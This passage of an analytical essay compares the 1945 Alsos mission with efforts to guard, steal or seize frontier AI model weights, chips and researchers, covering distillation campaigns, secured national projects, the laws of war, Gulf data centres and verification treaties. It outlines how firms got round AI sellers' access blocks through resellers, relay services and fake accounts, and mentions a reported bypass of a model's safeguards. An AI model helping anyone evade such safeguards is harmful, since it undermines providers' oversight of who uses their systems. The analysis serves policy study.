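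American companies don't sell their most capable models in China, so the firms went through intermediaries. Some used cloud providers or resellers that stripped out information about the customer. Others used "transfer stations", grey-market services that relay requests from places the seller allows. Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions that their employers had bought in bulk. When a seller blocked one path, software switched the requests to another. The firms also tested answers for signs that the seller had tampered with them.

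They wanted the models' step-by-step reasoning as well as their skill at programming, mathematics and acting as agents. According to the agencies, Moonshot used large amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, so the whole process took three months at most. MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to develop its own software, and added instructions meant to make the tool behave like a MiniMax product.

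Ten billion tokens of text take up roughly 40 gigabytes, a fiftieth of the 2-terabyte weights file in the earlier example. A cap on outgoing data would not stop this, because the sellers' business is sending answers to customers. The sellers discovered it from their own usage records. In February 2026, Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of making more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

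The agencies say DeepSeek used a dozen models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but their list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but the date range would still be wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes an OpenAI model whose weights anyone may download. These mistakes don't refute the main charge, which fits what Anthropic found, but they make the details less reliable.

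When Nature published DeepSeek's paper on R1 in September 2025, the company's researchers denied having deliberately distilled OpenAI's models, but said that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers generated by those models. Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with American officials in July. American companies do routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, and the advisory accepts that the technique is legitimate. The American complaint is about disguised customers who break the seller's terms of use.

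It is harder to say how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. The agencies call it the core of these firms' development, "not merely a supplement". One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several, and Toner took the same view in her Senate testimony. The agencies infer its importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale is evidence of how much the firms wanted the answers and doesn't establish how much worse their models would be without them. Blocking a firm's access for long enough to see whether its next model falls behind would provide better evidence.

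The campaigns offer a small piece of evidence that the firms behind them did not have the weights of Claude Fable 5. A firm with the weights could have generated as many answers as it liked on its own chips, without resellers or fake accounts, yet these firms kept paying for answers. This is little evidence either way about whether the Chinese intelligence services have the weights, since they might hold a stolen model without sharing it with a company that would put it on sale.

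The agencies recommended that American companies watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find with each other, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altering the answers would make the stolen data less useful without alerting the thief, but any honest customer mistaken for a distiller would also get worse answers without knowing it.

### Hiring, and states that stop researchers leaving

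Most know-how probably moves legally, with people who change jobs. California law makes almost all agreements not to join a competitor void, so a researcher at one San Francisco laboratory can quit and start at another the next week. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The next month Meta made Shengjia Zhao, one of ChatGPT's creators, the chief scientist of its new laboratory. In Britain, where such agreements can be valid, Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some departing staff not to work for a competitor for up to a year. Some methods lose their value within weeks, so much of what the person knew could be out of date by the end of that year.

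Researchers also move to companies in other countries. Wu Yonghui, a senior Google researcher, left in early 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI, and Tencent named him its chief AI scientist in December 2025. It is unclear how much a rival's progress depends on such hires. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University found that more than half of the roughly 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's main papers had never studied or worked outside China.

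China has begun to limit where its AI researchers go. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, fearing that they might give away secrets or that the Americans might detain them as bargaining chips. Soon after, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports. In March 2026, according to the Financial Times, officials barred two founders of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots, from leaving the country while they reviewed its sale to Meta. These reports rely largely on unnamed sources, and they don't show how many people the limits affect.

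Other governments restrict people too, though usually less directly. Taiwan requires people who work on certain state-funded technologies to get approval before visiting mainland China. Since October 2022 the United States has required its citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips in China. The rule does not restrict where they live, but it led a number of engineers to leave Chinese firms.

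The United States has tried holding a scientist in peacetime, with poor results. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket engineer, helped question captured German scientists for the US Army in 1945. In 1950 the government withdrew his security clearance over alleged Communist ties, then kept him from leaving the country for five years, partly so that the secrets he knew would go out of date. It let him go to China in 1955, where he became a leading figure in the country's missile programme. His secrets were older by then, but he was still a first-rate engineer, and he had a grievance. Keeping AI researchers from leaving a country would have the same weakness if the government later let them go. While the limits last, they keep the researchers' skill from rivals, but they may also make it harder to attract the most capable people.

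### What a field team could have stopped

Nearly everything Alsos took required its members to be in the building, or at least in the town. Among the AI cases, only the hidden recorder depended on someone entering a particular room.

| Channel | Where the taker had to be | What a team at the developer's site could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion from outside | Anywhere with a connection | Disconnected the network |
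| Employee copying files | On the staff | Searched devices, though Ding used the network |
| Hidden recorder | In the room | Found it, as OpenAI's staff did |
| Distillation | Anywhere, through a reseller | Shut down the service for everyone |
| Hiring | Anywhere | Held the person, where the law allowed |

Stopping Ding would have required someone to read the logs in 2022. When the FBI searched his home and accounts in January 2024, it could recover the files he had kept but could not prove that no other copies existed. The search was lawful and unopposed because it took place on territory the United States controlled and Google supported it. Agents looking for the same files in Shanghai would not have had these advantages.

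A team sent to the firms that benefited from the distillation campaigns would also arrive late. All six firms in the advisory have released open-weight models, so much of what they gained from American models is now available to anyone with an internet connection. Seizing their offices could not take those models back, but it would yield unreleased models and stored answers from American models, which would help in judging how much the firms had depended on distillation.

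To find out how far a rival had got, Goudsmit had to read other people's letters in Strasbourg. An analyst can now easily assess any AI model on public sale by buying a subscription and testing it. To assess an unreleased model, the analyst still needs something like those letters, or access to the meetings where the company discusses the model. According to the Justice Department, meetings in OpenAI's bugged conference room often covered the company's unpublished technical progress.

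## Proposals for taking AI assets into custody, and the objections

People who want governments to guard AI more closely tend to compare it with the Manhattan Project, and hardly ever with Alsos, the mission Groves sent into Germany. In "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his widely read 2024 manifesto *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner likens stolen weights to the Nazis getting a perfect copy of every bomb built at Los Alamos. Nobody seems to have published a detailed account of what an Alsos for AI would do, and the published proposals mostly concern a government guarding its own country's developers.

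### A secured national project

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) gives the most detailed plan. The Harris brothers, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including former special forces soldiers, intelligence officers and AI researchers. They argue that until American AI companies are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose," because a rival who steals a model gets the benefit of the training run without paying for it. Since China's agencies can spy on American companies and American agencies may not, China could learn of an American breakthrough before Washington does. Faster research in a badly guarded company might therefore help China at least as much as the United States.

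They add that guarding the files is not enough. If a rival wrecks a secure data centre during a race, the owner must either stop work or move it to a less secure site, where the rival can steal it. In November 2024 the brothers toured a large data centre with former special forces operators. One operator estimated that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component, and the site's head of security thought repairs would take six months to a year. Fixing that weakness would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Shielding the buildings against eavesdropping on their electronic signals would cost much more, and the teams studying whether an existing site could be upgraded have so far concluded that it can't.

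Harris and Harris want new data centres, far from cities, staffed by vetted people. The Department of Energy would probably oversee the project, but the AI companies would run it, because most of the officials Harris and Harris interviewed doubted that the government could. Private investors would keep paying for the research in return for profits from whatever the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, oversight, and research on controlling the models. The project would also attack Chinese AI efforts from the start, which makes it a combination of Los Alamos and Alsos. Groves also ran both, but he began Alsos more than a year after the bomb project.

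Much of their evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and they blacked out long passages, so readers can't check how the attacks would work. Company insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing leading models' weights, but no public evidence confirms this. The argument doesn't depend on that claim, because the security reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 are enough to show that a determined state would have a good chance of stealing them.

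### Objections to the national project

Staff might refuse to join. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, said in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go to a startup instead. By one count, nearly half of the best AI researchers come from China, and the government might never finish background checks on many of them. Harris and Harris warn that Chinese intelligence also pressures American citizens with relatives in China. Vetting people on that basis would deprive a project of many loyal researchers, and the United States lost Qian Xuesen to China's missile programme through this sort of suspicion.

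Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, replied to Ball that the strictest rules would apply only to the small groups who need to read the weights. That reply is weaker for training know-how, which many more people have. Harris and Harris answer that many researchers see their work as a calling and would put up with a lot to stay at the centre of it. Los Alamos recruited on that basis, but during a world war, when no rival private bomb laboratories were offering physicists large bonuses.

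A secured project would also be slower. Harris and Harris admit that searching phones, monitoring staff and checking travel histories would delay research and annoy the researchers. They accept this because they think an unprotected lead is worth nothing. That seems too strong, and they partly contradict it themselves when they advise keeping a large advantage in chips in case the weights get out. Even after a theft, the original owner could use its extra chips to run more copies of the model than the thief and get better results from each one.

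Another worry is that such a project would speed up the race it is meant to win. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, written in mid-2026, argues that each government reads the other's controls as preparation for war. That year Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's dispute with the company as proof that Washington would override any private limits. American analysts often treat China's companies as nationalised already. Harris and Harris reply that any company or government close to building a superweapon will provoke a response. That is probably true of a model everyone knows to be dangerous. But a state project that carries out sabotage abroad leaves a rival very little doubt about its purpose, while a private company's purpose can be ambiguous.

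Custody also raises the question of who would control the resulting system. Harris and Harris want several leaders to approve the riskiest training runs, with checks like those on the use of nuclear weapons, so that no single person could misuse the system. But the secrecy that keeps out spies also keeps out the legislators, judges and journalists who would normally notice abuse. When Harry Truman, as a senator, tried to look into the Manhattan Project's spending, the Secretary of War asked him to stop. Truman learned what the project was for only after he became president in April 1945, less than four months before Hiroshima.

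### Control without ownership

According to an article in The Cairo Review, a sudden takeover of an American developer is unlikely, and government control is more likely to grow in stages. First, the government would require companies to report large training runs, security incidents and test results. Next, it would gain a say over who may use a model and whether its weights may be released. Then it would bring the companies into classified work, with secure facilities for selected models and priority access to chips and power. Outright seizure would come only if all this failed or a crisis struck.

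The federal government has already taken some steps in this direction. In June 2026, an executive order created a voluntary process for developers to let federal agencies test models for 30 days before release. The same month, the government temporarily restricted access to Claude Fable 5 because of a reported way around its safeguards, although the law did not clearly establish who could make that decision.

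The best argument for the gradual approach is that it keeps the competition and private money that produced the models. It also avoids a legal fight like the one in 1952, when Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. Beijing has fewer legal obstacles, but it also seems unlikely to seize a company soon. It can already direct its companies through licensing, state purchasing and access to computing power. A company that lost its best researchers in a takeover could also fall behind, however many chips the state gave it.

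The weakness of this approach is that it gives the government access to a model without custody of it. The government can assess the model during a 30-day test, but it cannot control how well the company guards the files for the rest of the year. Only the secure facilities of the third stage would change that.

### Taking a rival's assets

Most leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons. Germany had none in 1945, which is part of why Pash could drive into Haigerloch. A foreign army is very unlikely to occupy San Francisco or Hangzhou. An Alsos-style seizure is somewhat more plausible in a collapsing state or in a smaller country that hosts another country's data centres.

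There is a precedent for securing dangerous assets after a collapse. When the Soviet Union broke up, Kazakhstan had about 600 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium at a metals plant. In 1994, in Project Sapphire, an American team packed the uranium and flew it to Oak Ridge. The United States and others also paid for a centre in Moscow that gave Soviet weapons scientists grants for civilian research, so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. The Americans did not need to use force because the governments that controlled the territory agreed to these efforts.

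With or without consent, a team would start with a target list, and physical sites would be easier to identify than in 1945. A large data centre uses as much electricity as a city, and its construction is visible in satellite images. Researchers can be identified from their papers. But the team would probably miss the people who hold the encryption keys and the places where the company stores its back-up copies, which matter more than the building.

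Timing would be much harder than it was for Alsos, which could arrive a few days late and still find the uranium because the Germans had to move it by hand and bury it. An AI developer with a fast connection could send its weights abroad within the hour. If the raiders cut the connections before they arrived, they might lock themselves out of the encrypted disks, and they could not risk switching off any machine that was still running.

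A team that seized encrypted model files would need help from the company's staff, as Alsos needed Karl Wirtz to find the hidden uranium. Wirtz knew where it was, but if a company had split its decryption keys among several people, no single engineer could unlock the files.

However, people would be worth finding for what they know. A frontier developer has thousands of employees, so no team could collect most of the senior people in ten days, as Alsos did in Württemberg. In a collapsing state it might not have to, because many of the staff would want to leave, just as Riehl moved west of Berlin in the hope that the British or Americans would reach him first. Job offers, visas and flights out would probably bring in more researchers than arrests would. Other states could make the same offers, so the team would still be competing for researchers.

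The comparison with Alsos fails because model weights can be copied. Seizing every disk on the site would not deny others the weights if a backup survived elsewhere, unless that backup was encrypted and the team could destroy every copy of the key.

One person with a drive could remove the weights, but moving the chips would take much longer. Lansdale's trucks made about 26 trips a day and carried just under four tons each. If the same trucks took two 1.4-ton racks at a time, clearing a site with 100,000 modern chips would take almost four weeks, and many of the racks would probably arrive broken. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) contrasts single Nvidia H100 and H200 processors, which are small enough to smuggle, with the Cerebras WSE-3, a much larger chip that is far harder to steal.

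The team would probably do best at assessment. It would learn far more from a company's internal messages, test results and training logs than Goudsmit learned from the Strasbourg letters, and AI models could go through these records in hours. The team would also share Goudsmit's main advantage of reading candid sources, because engineers writing to each other about a failed training run have no reason to exaggerate.

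If the rival publishes its weights, as most of the leading Chinese developers do, a custody team would have even less to take. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes how the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. A team sent to Hangzhou could do nothing about copies already running elsewhere. It could take only the chips, the staff and whatever the company had not yet published.

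The chips would still be worth taking. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) argues that a country that wants its own AI needs model weights, but that weights alone are not enough. It notes that the developer of Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models, recommends running it on connected groups of at least 64 AI chips.

### What the law would allow

The Hague Regulations of 1907, which govern how an army may treat occupied territory, were in force when Alsos reached Germany. They let an occupier take the enemy state's movable property if it is useful in war. An occupier may not confiscate private property, but it may seize weapons, "munitions of war" and equipment for transport or communication, which it must later return with compensation. The regulations also protect scientific institutions, even state-owned ones, which is hard to reconcile with the stripping of Heisenberg's institute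 in Hechingen. The Allies had a better argument under a separate rule that allows an army to seize property during the fighting if the necessities of war demand it.

Most AI developers are private companies, so the legality of seizing their chips or weights would depend largely on whether these count as munitions. In 1956 a court in Singapore ruled that Japan had no right to take privately owned oil from the ground during the war, because crude oil that still needed extracting and refining was not a munition. Weights are harder to classify because they need no refining but do nothing without a data centre.

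It isn't settled whether data is property. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) records the views of a group of lawyers on how the laws of war apply to computer operations. Most of them thought that data is not an "object" under the rules on what an army may attack, because nobody can see or touch it. The International Committee of the Red Cross disagrees, on the grounds that replacing paper files with digital ones should not weaken their protection. On the majority's reasoning, soldiers who copied a company's weights and left the originals might not have confiscated anything, although they would have broken the rules if they carried off the disks. The line can look arbitrary, because a printed copy of the weights is plainly property. *classified frontier* (2026), an essay on a personal blog, mentions that the business professor Ethan Mollick had the weights of GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, printed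 as a book.

The rules on people are much clearer, and much stricter than in 1945. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 forbids an occupier to deport civilians from occupied territory, whatever its motive, and treats unlawful deportation as a war crime. The occupier may intern civilians or tell them where to live if security makes it absolutely necessary, but only inside the territory. It may not use physical or moral coercion to get information from them. Under these rules, Britain could not lawfully have taken Heisenberg and Hahn to Farm Hall against their will, and the Soviet deportations of October 1946 would also have been illegal.

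A captor could move scientists serving in the enemy's armed forces, because they would be prisoners of war. Civilians could still go abroad voluntarily. A lawful mission like Alsos could therefore question and hire willing civilian researchers, but could not kidnap unwilling ones. None of these rules would excuse a raid in peacetime, which would break the general ban on using force in another country.

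### Data centres in other countries

A government that hosts an AI data centre already controls the territory, which Alsos needed armies to achieve. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build very large AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* lists seizing the chips among the things a Gulf state might try if it fell out with Washington. Local law might also let it take less drastic steps, such as demanding data from the operator or ordering changes to how the site works. Conventus Law explains that the CLOUD Act lets American police demand data that American companies store abroad, but a court order would not give the United States physical control of the site.

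Theft by third countries would also become easier. Yusuf Mahmood, a research fellow at RAND, told the newsletter Transformer that weights would be significantly harder to protect abroad. Pilz, another expert it interviewed, expected that China could steal them much more easily there, partly because American agencies are less able to investigate outside the United States.

Before dawn on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain (RUSI, *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*). Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli air strikes. The sites were still offline in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), and Amazon had told customers to move their data to other regions.

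In April, Iran's armed forces also published a video with a map purportedly showing Stargate UAE, a $30 billion data centre being built near Abu Dhabi with OpenAI and other American companies. The site's location was not publicly known, but two people told Reuters the map was right. Reuters reported that the Emirates now plan to spread the rest of the project over several sites, bury some buildings, perhaps put the most sensitive data inside mountains, and add air defences (The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026)). The Emirati company leading the project said work was progressing as planned.

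Nobody tried to take anything in these attacks, but they show that an owner needs to decide in advance what to do with each kind of asset when a site is in danger.

| Asset abroad | Guard it | Move it | Erase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Needs the host's goodwill | Minutes to hours | Costs nothing if a copy exists at home |
| Chips | Needs air defences and the host's goodwill | Weeks | Impossible; the owner could only wreck them |
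| Staff | Needs the host's protection | One flight, if the border is open | Not applicable |

Erasing is the obvious choice for weights, and an owner that keeps the encryption keys at home can make the stored copies unreadable without sending anyone. The chips are the bigger problem, because a host that seized them could run any open-weight model on them, and their owner could do little about it from another continent.

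Spreading a project over many sites protects it from missiles but gives spies more targets, because each new site adds guards, technicians and network links, and every site that runs a model has the weights in memory. The Brookings researchers think the useful question is which kinds of work can go to which countries. They note that a training run can be almost anywhere, while computers that answer users' questions respond faster when they are near those users. That suggests keeping training and unreleased models at home, and serving customers abroad with models whose theft the developer could survive.

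Washington has mostly tried to control AI chips. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a 132-page rule that restricts their sale to outside companies' data centres in countries under American arms embargoes, including China. The rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk of diversion (Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The Emirates are not among the five. Sales restrictions can deny a country only the chips that haven't left yet.

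### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, proposed deterring a rival without taking anything from it. If one state tried to gain overwhelming AI power, the others would sabotage it, first with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and, if those failed, perhaps with strikes on its data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected to be sabotaged. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and thought it more or less existed already.

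Data centres are large, fragile targets, and attacking them would not require an occupation. Harris and Harris heard about a data centre attack that would have cost less than a car, and Iran's drones put three sites out of service for months.

But sabotage, like the air raid on Oranienburg, delays a rival without disarming it. Harris and Harris credit Hendrycks himself with the point that wrecking a data centre may temporarily stop a state from using or improving its best model but won't destroy the model, because a copy of the weights is fairly easy to keep safe. A six-month delay could decide a race, but it would achieve less if both sides only want to stop each other, because the owner would still have the weights after rebuilding.

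The threat also depends on a state knowing when a rival is close to the line, which is hard to judge because the models that matter are the ones a company hasn't released. The Americans overestimated Germany's progress towards a bomb for years, even with leading physicists reading the journals. A government that made the same mistake today might bomb a data centre for no reason and start a war.

### Verified agreements

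Two governments could instead agree on limits and check that both are keeping them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how the United States and China might do this. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips with a fast internal network and a very slow link to the outside could still answer users' questions, but would be little use in a large training run spread over many groups.

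For models already trained, Scher and Thiergart suggest security strong enough to keep the weights from leaving a data centre, combined with close monitoring of that data centre. Gekker and colleagues think the tamper-proof hardware that developers want for protecting weights from thieves could also let a government prove where its model was running. Each state would keep custody of its own models, at a few known sites. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposing to halt dangerous advances while people keep using current AI.

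Counting chips and posting inspectors could begin soon, but most of the other methods need years of research. Politics may be the larger obstacle. Harris and Harris report that no national security professional they spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously, given how little trust there is. They still want the United States to develop tools for verifying a treaty without trust. An article in The Cairo Review predicts only narrow understandings, for instance on model theft, incident reporting and crisis communication.

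A government could still cheat by hiding a copy of the weights, and no inspector could rule that out. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track the chips, which come from a small number of factories and are hard to make in secret. To run a hidden model the size of Kimi K3 well, a government would need dozens of untracked chips, and to run it on a scale that would worry its rivals, it would need thousands.
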